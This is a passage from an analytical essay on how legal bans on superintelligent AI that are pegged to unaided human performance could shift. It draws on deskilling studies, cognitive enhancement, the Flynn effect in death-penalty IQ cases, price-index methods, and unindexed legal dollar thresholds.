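A regulator who wants to measure unaided people has to keep them from using AI, which proved difficult in pilot studies. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such supervision, hidden AI use would raise the measured baseline even as unaided skill fell. Some developers also now decline to work without AI at all.

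Even a few minutes of AI use can lower later scores. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults. Some participants could use GPT-5 to solve problems, then lost it without warning before the last three. In the first experiment, on fractions, this group solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who never had AI. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken before any AI help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% against 89%.

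Adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, but the people who used AI had practised less during the session, and in two of the three experiments they also skipped significantly more of the last problems. Liu and colleagues think instant answers make unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. In a legal test, contestants who came straight from their usual AI-assisted work could therefore score lower than they would after a day without AI.

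Liu and colleagues did not vary how easy it was to get help, but *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker solvers to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that the help made them worse.

The effect may be smaller among top experts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that suggested AI use was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite contests. One likely reason is that people qualify for such contests by showing skill they already have, which excludes those who let AI do their practice. A law that compares AI with the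 best experts may therefore have a steadier baseline than one that uses the median adult.

None of this establishes that unaided skill is falling across a population. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to settle because the controlled experiments that can measure learning are small, and the records of AI use that cover many people do not show what they learn.

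### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation has a longer record, because airline pilots have relied on automation for much of their flying for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read its instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers usually did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that those with little recent practice flew less precisely.

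These studies suggest that people lose parts of a skill at different rates. The pilots' baseline would move little if a task basket consisted mainly of physical control, but more if the basket stressed navigation and spotting failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to the loss of skill with notices in 2013 and 2017 that encouraged airlines to let pilots practice flying by hand when their workload is low.

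### A simulation of delegation and forgetting

A mathematical model published in 2026 explores how far such losses could go. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that learning requires some existing skill, that it requires practice, and that people forget skills they don't use. Let U be unaided skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of work that people delegate to AI. Skill then changes over time according to

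dU/dt = α(U + ε)(1 − U)(1 − D) − βUD

The first part is learning. It happens at rate α, only on the share of work that people still do themselves, and it slows as skill approaches its maximum. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start again. The second part is forgetting, at rate β, which grows with delegation. A further equation governs delegation itself:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − U) + δD]

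Here K is the AI's ability on the same scale as U. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. The parameter γ sets the speed of the first effect, and δ sets the strength of the second. Delegation lowers skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads to more delegation.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with varying behaviour over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at a K of 0.90. Practice without AI partly prevented the loss. At a K of 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53.

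The collapse comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed one. The evidence behind the forgetting rates is also thin. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues chose the rate that reproduces the Polish fall of 21% in 12 weeks, −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. A formula with one adjustable number can always match one data point, and the Polish fall may partly reflect workload. For aviation, they treated the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% fall in average skill, which is a different quantity. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and acknowledge that this can't establish a cause. They call the threshold near 0.85 a "model-derived hypothesis".

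Their most alarming claim is that lost skill is practically irreversible, so a society that delegates for a decade might need centuries to recover. The first equation supports this less than they suggest. They estimate that recovery from near zero takes roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But solving the equation with no delegation (D = 0) shows that skill rises from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. The same formula applies to a beginner who has never used AI, so recovery takes centuries only if learning the skill for the first time would too.

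### A line that falls from 150 to 120

Even a partial loss of unaided skill can make a lawful system illegal. System 1 from the earlier example scores 140 and is legal under a line of 150, which is 1.5 times the unaided experts' score of 100. If experts come to rely on AI over the next few years and their unaided score drops by a fifth, to 80 (about the same proportion as in the Polish study), the line falls to 1.5 × 80 = 120. System 1 is then illegal, although nobody has changed it.

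When experts lose skill, a legal threshold set a fixed number of points above their score falls less than one set a fixed percentage above it. If the law covers systems that beat the experts by more than 50 points, a drop in the experts' score from 100 to 80 lowers the threshold from 150 to 130.

| System's score | Experts score 100 (line 150) | Experts score 80, margin of 1.5 times (line 120) | Experts score 80, margin of 50 points (line 130) |
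|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | legal | legal | legal |
| 125 | legal | illegal | legal |
| 140 | legal | illegal | illegal |
| 160 | illegal | illegal | illegal |

Under the American "match or exceed" wording, a system that scores 90 would be legal while the experts score 100 but would become illegal once their score fell to 80.

A loss of skill in only a few fields has less effect. If human scores fall by a fifth in two of ten equally weighted domains, the overall human score falls from 100 to 96 and the line from 150 to 144, so System 1 stays legal. The rule on preparation also matters, because if the experts are only out of practice, a month of work without AI could bring their score back to 100 and the line back to 150. Unaided ability might also rise, for example through better teaching, which would raise the line.

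AI companies can therefore move this baseline too, but downwards, because each popular product may leave people with less practice. A company whose widely used system scores 115 could unintentionally make a competitor's system that scores 125 illegal.

### Whether the line should fall

The falling line is a fault for legislators who worry about what a system can do on its own, because System 1 gains no new abilities during the example. Its developer would face the legal risk described earlier for a falling baseline.

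Banning the system could also hurt the people who had come to depend on it. In the later months of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. If a law had banned the AI at that point, doctors would have found adenomas at the lower rate, at least until they regained their skill.

The argument for letting the baseline fall is that people have to check what AI does, and if they get worse at checking, a system of constant ability becomes harder to control. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to catch mistakes in AI-written code. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about medicine in a letter about the Polish study, where they say human control requires teams that can recognize when automation misleads them.

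Unaided skill also matters as a fallback when people can't trust their tools. In the earlier example, System 4 scored 4.2 times as high as overseers who had to work without the previous system. If the overseers' score fell from 100 to 80, System 4's would be 5.25 times as high. A baseline that allows AI tools would not show this loss.

An average score on a broad range of tasks does not measure how well the people who oversee AI find its errors. The average could fall because office workers had stopped doing long division, even though the engineers who test AI systems were as good as ever. It could also hold steady while those engineers got worse, and then the legal threshold would stay the same when it ought to move.

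A criminal ban is also a poor remedy for lost skill. Van de Sande and colleagues call what happened to the Polish doctors "skill reallocation", meaning that people practise one part of a job less and focus more on others. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

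If reviewers' unaided scores dropped from 100 to 80, a regulator would do more good by requiring them to practise, as aviation authorities encourage pilots to do, than by lowering the line to 120. It could leave the line at 150 while they practised. A supporter of the falling line could answer that a ban also forces people to practise, citing Park and colleagues' simulation, in which people had 2.7 times as much skill when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when it never failed. But an outage is temporary and affects everyone who uses the tool, whereas a ban would permanently remove System 1 and leave people free to rely on any system that scored below 120.

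## Cognitive enhancement and rising human ability

Unaided people can also become more capable, which would loosen a ban that compares AI with them. If unaided experts improved from 100 to 110, a limit set at 1.5 times their score would rise from 150 to 165, and a system that scores 160 would become legal. Cognitive enhancement raises a person's own mental ability through drugs, devices, genetic selection or training. Scores can also rise without deliberate enhancement, as intelligence test scores did for most of the twentieth century.

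### Tools and enhancements

A calculator gives its user the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, use this example to distinguish tools from enhancements, which alter how the person functions. In their sense, an enhancement either improves someone beyond what is "normal" or gives them a capability that normal people lack.

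A tester needs a more practical distinction, between help that can be taken away for the test, such as a calculator, and help that can't, such as a good education. The two distinctions usually give the same result, but some cases are hard to classify.

| Case | Does it alter the person's own functioning? | Can a tester remove it? | Suggested rule for an unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | yes, for some hours | yes, by waiting | exclude, with stated exceptions |
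| Implant that stimulates the brain | yes, while it is on | usually, by switching it off | exclude |
| Implant that runs an AI model | disputed | usually, by disconnecting the model | exclude as an AI tool |
| Birth after embryo selection | yes, for life | no | include |
| Years of teaching by an AI tutor | yes | only the tutor, not the learning | include |

Erler and Müller classify stimulants as enhancements, but a tester can treat them like tools because contestants can stop taking them. Sports bodies already ban amphetamine, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and modafinil as doping, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*. Coffee is harder to exclude because daily drinkers may do worse than normal without it. A statute could allow it.

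Switching off an implant is fair only if the contestant doesn't need it to take part. Some paralysed people control a computer through electrodes in the brain and couldn't enter an answer without them. Erler and Müller call such a device a therapeutic enhancement, because it restores a normal ability (using a computer) through an abnormal one (controlling it by thought). A tester could allow it for the same reason they would allow glasses.

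An implant that runs an AI model does the same work as a model on a phone, so a law that excludes one should exclude the other. Otherwise a contestant could use the tested system through the implant, and a ban on systems that "exceed" people would again cover nothing. A developer might object that the implant is now part of the person. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that an outside object can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably available, easy to reach, habitually consulted and more or less automatically trusted. But a chatbot on a phone could meet those conditions too. Erler and Müller call Clark's thesis controversial, and under a law that adopted it, no heavy user of AI would count as unaided.

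Embryo selection leaves nothing for a tester to remove, and the tester might not know it had happened. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can choose among their embryos by a genetic score, and the child grows up like anyone else. People also keep what they learn from an AI tutor, as they would after lessons from a human teacher. A test without the tutor will show whether a student can work only when it is present.

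### Stimulants, implants and embryo selection

Stimulants have small effects on cognition in healthy adults. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined placebo-controlled studies in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* and measured effects in standard deviations, the typical spread of individual scores. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 overall and 0.43 on recall. Modafinil improved it by 0.12 overall, and d-amphetamine had no significant effect. Intelligence tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.21 would equal about three points if it carried over to them.

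Other studies broadly agree. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, found that methylphenidate helped healthy men remember material a day after learning it and that caffeine helped sustained attention, but modafinil improved nothing they measured. *Enhancement stimulants* reports a placebo-controlled study of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures. That study could detect only medium-sized or larger effects, so it doesn't contradict findings of small ones. *Pills or Push-Ups*, an older review, gives a much higher figure of 1.4 for methylphenidate, but concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a sharp gap between expectations of smart drugs and their actual effects.

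Gains on simple tests may not carry over to hard problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults packing puzzles where they had to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. On stimulants they spent longer and tried more moves, but the value of their solutions fell. In a 2017 trial by Franke and colleagues, 39 chess players on stimulants thought longer and lost more games on time. They scored better only after the researchers left out the games lost on time or adjusted for game length. A drug's benefit in a legal test would therefore depend partly on the time limit.

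Brain implants have much larger effects, but mostly on patients who have lost an ability. Willett and colleagues (2023) enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to communicate through implanted electrodes at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Hampson and colleagues (2018) improved the memory of epilepsy patients by more than a third by stimulating the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Those patients already had electrodes for medical reasons, and many had memory problems, so the result is weak evidence about healthy experts. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had its device. Musk hopes that implants will eventually give people superhuman intelligence, but Erler and Müller note that the details are unclear. Headbands that read brain activity from outside the skull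 are easier to sell, though researchers have questioned whether they measure attention reliably.

The predicted gain from embryo selection depends on how well a genetic score predicts intelligence. Let R² be the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and let E be how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. E is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Embryos of the same couple have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so the expected gain over choosing at random is roughly

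gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × E

If the score explains 5% of the variation, the gain is 2.8 points with five embryos and 3.7 with ten. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores of the time, with a wide range for any one child. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising more than six points from ten embryos. By the formula, that would require a score that explains about 13.5% of the variation. A score that explains that much among unrelated people can explain less among siblings, because it partly reflects family circumstances. Nobody can yet check the predictions against the adult test scores of children selected as embryos.

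Embryo selection, drugs, implants and AI teaching are all unlikely to move a legal baseline soon. IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births in 2023. If all those parents had chosen embryos and each child had gained six IQ points, the average for that year's children would have risen by 0.16 points, and they would reach working age in the 2040s. Testers can exclude drugs and implants. AI teaching could have an effect sooner, since it reaches people already at school. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher raised Nigerian students' test scores by 0.31 standard deviations. But the study compared the sessions with no extra teaching, and its test covered the material taught, not general ability.

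### The Flynn effect

Intelligence tests show how a human baseline changes over decades. To norm a new test, its publisher gives it to a large sample of people and sets their average score at 100. The publisher of the WAIS-5, the current version of the most widely used adult test, normed it on 2,020 Americans between February 2023 and January 2024. An IQ is therefore a person's position relative to such a sample, and the date of the norms is a reference date.

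Later generations score higher on IQ tests when judged by older norms. In the United States, this rise, known as the Flynn effect, has averaged about three points a decade for most of a century. Proposed causes include better nutrition, less exposure to lead, longer schooling and more experience with tests. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that people are more intelligent in everyday life. Abstract reasoning has improved while mental arithmetic has declined, so how much a human baseline rises would depend on which tasks it includes.

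If IQ test performance rose by three points a decade, the average person in 2076 would score 115 on the norms of 2026. A law that banned systems scoring above 160 on current norms would become looser each time the publisher normed the test again. After fifty years, answers that had earned 160 would earn 145, whereas they would still earn 160 if the law fixed the norms at 2026. The law should state any margin above the human baseline in points, because IQ has no true zero and "1.5 times as intelligent" has no meaning on its scale.

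The rise in IQ scores may be slowing. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) uses studies in which people took both an old test and the new one. The 186 adults averaged 101.6 on the WAIS-IV, normed in 2007 and 2008, and 99.7 on the WAIS-5, a difference of 1.9 points, or 1.2 a decade. A separate comparison with 98 sixteen-year-olds also gave 1.2 points a decade. The samples were small, and the pandemic fell between the two sets of norms. The publisher also cut the number of subtests behind the main score from ten to seven, so part of the apparent change may come from the test instead of the people.

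Several European countries have reported falling IQ scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose with birth year until the mid-1970s and then fell. The same pattern appeared between brothers, which points to environmental causes rather than differences between families. Winter and colleagues cite a study that gave a short reasoning test to more than 10,000 adolescents in the United States. Scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 but fell by 4.9 among those below 70. A drafter therefore can't infer from a rise in the average how the best experts' abilities are changing.

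A regulator who tests the same contestants every year could also mistake practice for rising ability. Adults under 70 who took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, gained 3.7 points on average, more than a decade's growth at the traditional rate of the Flynn effect. The regulator would need new contestants or new tasks.

### Norm dates in death-penalty cases

American courts have argued about norm dates for more than twenty years because an execution can depend on them. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing a person with an intellectual disability violates the Constitution, and left states to decide how to apply the rule. To find a disability, states usually require an IQ of about 70 or below, poor everyday functioning, and signs of both before age 18. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court held that states must allow for measurement error, so a score a few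 points above 70 doesn't rule out a disability.

Old test norms overstate a defendant's ability relative to people of his own time. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, whose diagnostic guidelines courts often consult, recommends subtracting 0.3 points for each year since the test was normed. Byron Black, whom a Tennessee jury had sentenced to death for murder, scored 73 on a test in 1993. Three defence experts subtracted four points for old norms, and the resulting score of 69 put him below the cut-off for intellectual disability instead of above it.

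The result also depends on the rate of correction. Winter and colleagues describe a prisoner, whom they call Jerome D., in a state that accepts adjusted scores up to 75. He scored 80 in 2024 on norms that were 16.5 years old. The traditional correction of 0.3 points a year lowers his score by about 5 points to 75, which is within the protected range. A correction of 1.2 points a decade lowers it by only about 2 points to 78, which is too high. Winter and colleagues ask courts to reconsider the traditional rate, although they acknowledge that this could lead to more executions.

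Courts disagree about whether to correct IQ scores for old norms at all. In *Black v. Carpenter* (2017), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, rejected Black's argument, finding no legal or scientific consensus that requires an across-the-board reduction. It treated old norms as one of many factors for an expert to weigh. Black's school test scores also counted against him. The lowest was 83, which would still have been 71 after deductions for measurement error and old norms. Chief Judge Guy Cole agreed with the result but declined to join the discussion of the Flynn effect, because the case didn't depend on it. Tennessee executed Black in August 2025.

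The Tennessee Supreme Court held in *Coleman v. State* (2011) that experts may take the Flynn effect into account. Among federal appeals courts, the Fourth Circuit sent a case back in 2005 because the trial judge had not considered the effect, while the Fifth Circuit stated in 2007 that it had not accepted the effect as scientifically valid. The Eleventh Circuit considered it in an Alabama case and still found that the defendant had no intellectual disability, according to *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard*. Winter and colleagues write that courts have typically applied the correction, but these courts were more divided.

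In 2026, the Supreme Court passed up a chance to give more guidance on IQ evidence. Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama, had five scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The justices had agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, not whether to correct them for old norms. In May, the Court dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. The New Republic inferred from the separate opinions that the vote was five to four. The dismissal left in place a lower court's decision that Smith could not be executed, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard, notes that it leaves the question to the states.

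Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, noted that neither side had proposed a single scientific method for combining scores. Justice Samuel Alito would have told courts that they could use a composite score, the median or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. Smith's median is 74. The trial court had instead relied partly on his lowest score, 72, which could mean a true IQ of 69 after allowing for error. A regulator with several test results for one group of experts would face the same choice, which could determine a developer's guilt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), Congress can't easily change a constitutional rule, though it could give federal defendants more protection based on IQ. In a superintelligence statute, however, Congress is free to choose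 the norm date and scoring method.

The death-penalty cases support specifying a norm date, but not using a fixed baseline in every law. A diagnosis of intellectual disability compares a defendant with his contemporaries, so using old norms is an error. But a ban meant to mark a dangerous level of ability should keep the old norms, because the ability of later generations is irrelevant to that level.

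### Whether "human" includes enhanced people

Suppose a statute refers only to "human cognitive performance", and a developer wants to compare its system with an expert who has a memory implant. The developer could argue that an enhanced person is plainly human. A court could apply "human" to people with implants, as the British judges in *Quintavalle* applied "embryo" to a new kind of embryo. Excluding enhanced people could also require testers to inspect genes and medical records. It would be strange to exclude someone because their parents chose an embryo but include someone whose parents paid for better schools.

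A prosecutor could answer, on Breyer's reasoning, that "human" is shorthand for the ability legislators had in mind in 2026, because the comparison would lose its purpose if a few people could raise the limit for everyone. This argument is strongest when the law refers to the best expert. If the best unenhanced expert scores 100 and one person with an implant scores 130, a limit set at 1.5 times the human score rises from 150 to 195. The same person would barely affect a baseline set by the median adult.

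The prosecutor's argument works better for implants and drugs than for embryo selection or education. A statute can exclude devices and drugs without declaring anyone less than human, because contestants can still take part without using them. People born after embryo selection should count as human contestants, and a fixed norm date would keep any gradual rise in their scores from changing the threshold.

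Enhanced people could also count as superintelligences themselves, rather than as part of the human baseline. Erler and Müller quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as "any intellect" that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, however it is built, which could include a person. The American bills refer to artificial systems, so they would not cover an expert with exceptional genes, but they could cover an implant that runs a powerful model. The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban possessing a system with even one precursor trait, so the person with the implant could face prosecution along with its manufacturer.

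## What price indexes show about fixed and moving references

A fixed norm date keeps test scores comparable over the years, but it does not determine how much each task should count once people spend their time differently. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because they must compare prices at two dates even though people buy different things at each.

### How a price index compares two dates

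A price index is the cost of a basket of goods at a later date divided by the cost of the same basket at an earlier date. The Consumer Price Index (CPI), the main US index, tracks the prices consumers pay for a "representative basket", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2020). But a basket that represents what shoppers buy at one date may not represent what they buy at the other.

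Let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quantity of each good at the earlier date, and p₁ and q₁ the price and quantity at the later one. The sign Σ means adding up over all goods. The Laspeyres index, which Étienne Laspeyres proposed in 1871, uses the old basket:

L = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

The Paasche index, which Hermann Paasche proposed three years later, uses the new basket:

P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

In lawyers' terms, the Laspeyres basket is a static reference and the Paasche basket a dynamic one.

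Suppose coffee and tea both cost $2 a cup, and a household buys six coffees and four teas a week. Then coffee goes up to $4, and the household switches to two coffees and eight teas.

| Index | Basket | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 6 coffees, 4 teas | $20 | $32 | 1.60 |
| Paasche | 2 coffees, 8 teas | $20 | $24 | 1.20 |

The price increases of 60% and 20% are both calculated correctly. The 60% figure doesn't account for the household's switch to tea, which spared it part of the increase. The 20% figure is calculated as if the household had always preferred tea, so it leaves out the loss of the coffee it used to enjoy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *An Introductory Look at the Chained Consumer Price Index* defines the ideal measure as the least a household would have to spend at the new prices to be as satisfied as before, divided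 by what it used to spend. The Laspeyres index can't be lower than this ideal, because the household could always keep buying the old basket.

The Törnqvist index is a compromise that uses both dates. It averages each good's share of spending at the two dates, raises the ratio of the good's new price to its old price to the power of that average, and multiplies the results for all goods. Coffee made up 60% of the household's spending before and 33% after, an average of about 47%. Coffee's price doubled and tea's did not change, so the index is 2^0.47, or about 1.38.

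A chained index repeats the comparison over short periods, such as a month, and multiplies the results, so the basket is never far out of date. But frequent updating can cause its own error. If coffee returns to $2 and the household goes back to its old habits, a chained Laspeyres index multiplies the first step, 1.60, by a second step of 20/24, because the basket of two coffees and eight teas now costs $20 instead of $24. The result is 1.33, a rise of a third, although every price is back where it started. Statisticians call this chain drift. In *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, Cage found substantial drift in a monthly chained Laspeyres index of American prices. In the coffee example, the Törnqvist steps cancel and the index returns to exactly 1.

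### The Boskin Commission's estimate of bias

In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, to study the accuracy of the CPI. Social Security pensions and income tax brackets rose with the index, so any error in it affected what the government paid and collected. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. The committee's print of the findings gives a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 points.

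An error of 1.1 percentage points a year makes a benefit about 14% too large after twelve years. Boskin and his fellow commissioners wrote in a later article that excessive indexing would add more than $1 trillion to the national debt over such a period.

The commission attributed about 0.4 points of the bias to substitution, as in the household's switch from coffee to tea. It attributed about 0.6 points to quality change and new goods together, and the remainder to shoppers moving to cheaper stores. Quality change causes bias when a product improves and statisticians treat its higher price as inflation. A tyre that costs 50% more but lasts twice as long, for example, costs less per mile. New goods cause bias when they enter the basket late. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983 but did not enter the CPI until 1998, so the index missed years of falling prices.

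The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Price Index* (2000) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its methods seven times between December 1996 and June 1999. Economists who later repeated the Boskin Commission's estimate still found a bias of a little under one percentage point a year. Better formulas can account for consumers switching between goods, but quality change and new goods require judgments about what counts as the same product.

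The bureau began publishing a chained CPI, which uses the Törnqvist formula, in August 2002. Congress adopted it for federal income tax brackets in the tax law of 2017. Social Security pensions and the official poverty line still follow older indexes with a fixed basket. The chained index usually rises about a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly, so Congress's choices lead to higher taxes and higher pensions than the opposite choices would.

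The chained index also takes longer to complete because it needs data on what people bought in the later month, so the bureau publishes a first value and revises it afterwards. The tax code uses the latest values available on a set date each year, so later revisions do not change tax bills already set. A superintelligence law that updated its task weights would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could be prosecuted because of a revision published after it released its system.

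### One AI system and two task baskets

Suppose an AI system does better than people at tasks A and B but worse at task C. In 2026 people spend 50% of their working time on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. By 2030 they have handed much of A and B to AI and spend more of their time on C.

| Task | Who is ahead | Weight in 2026 | Weight in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | 50 | 20 |
| B | AI | 30 | 20 |
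| C | people | 20 | 60 |
| Share on which AI is ahead | | 80% | 40% |

If a law bans systems that exceed people on "most tasks," this system is illegal with the 2026 weights and legal with the 2030 weights, although neither its performance nor people's has changed on any of the three tasks. S. 2938's phrase "most domains" also leaves open which weights to use.

Averaging the two sets of weights, as the Törnqvist formula does with spending shares, gives 35, 25 and 40. AI is then ahead on 60% of the basket, and the system is illegal. But if people go on moving until the current weights are 5, 5 and 90, AI is ahead on only 45% of the averaged basket, and the system becomes legal. Averaging therefore delays the change of verdict but does not prevent it.

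Present-day weights tend to keep such a ban from ever applying, because people leave the tasks on which AI is ahead. Let w be the share of working time that people spend on those tasks. Each year they move a fraction r of that time to tasks they still do better, and AI overtakes them on a fraction g of the rest. The next year's share is

w′ = (1 − r)w + g(1 − w)

and over time it settles at g/(g + r), which is more than half only if g is larger than r. The ban therefore goes on applying only if AI overtakes people faster than they can move away. If r is 20% and g is 10%, a share that starts at 80% falls to 66%, then 56%, then 49%. The ban stops applying in the third year, although AI has overtaken people on more tasks every year. Like the rule that lets people use last year's tools, this one restricts the speed of progress and sets no ceiling on ability.

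People don't always leave an activity that AI can do. They still play chess, and when AI makes a service cheaper, demand may grow so much that more people work on it. Frequent AI users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, which is the kind of shift the example assumes, but nobody has measured r for the whole economy.

Old weights have the opposite fault, since they may measure work that hardly anyone still does. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and less than 2% are now. A 1900 law against machines that outdo people at most work, using the weights of that time, might have covered tractors and combine harvesters long before any machine could write a letter. Those weights, though accurate for 1900, would have been a poor guide to what people had reason to fear from machines in 1950.

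The other two sources of bias in the CPI also have counterparts. A task can become harder while keeping the same name. Writing a market report, for example, becomes harder when clients expect more because they know AI can draft one. Comparing a 2030 system with 2026 reports would then overstate its lead over people working in 2030. New tasks, such as checking the work of a hundred AI agents, would be missing from a 2026 basket, as mobile phones once were from the CPI.

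Working time is also a doubtful measure of a task's importance. Very few people look for security flaws in power stations, so the task would have almost no weight in a basket based on working hours, whatever the year. Hendrycks and colleagues instead gave each of their ten domains a weight of ten percent. Equal weights don't drift, but they are as arbitrary as the choice of domains. Legislators worried about disasters could weight tasks by the harm a system could do with them, and those weights wouldn't shift when people changed occupations.

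### Legal amounts that nobody indexed

American law contains many dollar amounts that Congress or a regulator set once and never updated. Their history shows what can happen to a legal threshold when its number stays the same for fifty years.

Since 1972 the US Treasury has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, to help catch money launderers. At the time this was more than a typical household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that the equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million reports in the 2002 fiscal year and 20.9 million in 2023. If the threshold had risen with inflation, they would have filed at least 90% fewer in every year since 2014.

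Inflation is not the only cause of the increase in reports. GAO also mentions software that adds up a customer's transactions better than bank tellers do, while the move from cash to cards has probably reduced the number of reports. Law enforcement agencies looked up only about 5.4% of the reports from 2014 to 2023 in the government's main database. Yet an estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their work, so the current one has defenders even though legislators probably wouldn't choose it today.

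The $10,000 threshold was still in force in late 2026. A group of senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), which would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The proposed threshold is well under half of the inflation-adjusted amount. In July 2026 lawmakers of both parties pressed the head of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, to raise the threshold. She replied that officials might do so, but a related proposal for new rules had left it out, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. Along the Mexican border, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) tightened the requirement by making certain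 money services businesses report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

The second example is the test for an accredited investor, someone American law allows to buy risky private investments without the usual protections. People qualify with an income above $200,000, or $300,000 together with a spouse, or with a net worth above $1 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, adopted the definition in 1982 and has not adjusted these amounts for inflation, though in 2011 it stopped counting the value of people's main home toward net worth.

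Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, summarizes the SEC staff's review of the results. About 1.8% of American households qualified in 1983, and 18.5%, or 24.3 million, qualified in 2022. With indexed amounts, the 2022 figure would have been 6.5%. The staff expected about 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if nothing changed. Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, surveyed individuals instead of households and found that 12.6% qualified. This figure is lower than the staff's 2022 figure partly because it counts individuals, but it is still far above the 1983 figure.

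A fixed dollar threshold is hard to correct after years of inflation. Adjusting the thresholds fully for past inflation in 2022 would have taken accredited investor status away from nearly 16 million households. In 2020 the SEC asked for comment on a one-time adjustment, but commenters disagreed and it left the amounts unchanged. Two years later, its small-business advisers recommended keeping the existing amounts and indexing them only from then on.

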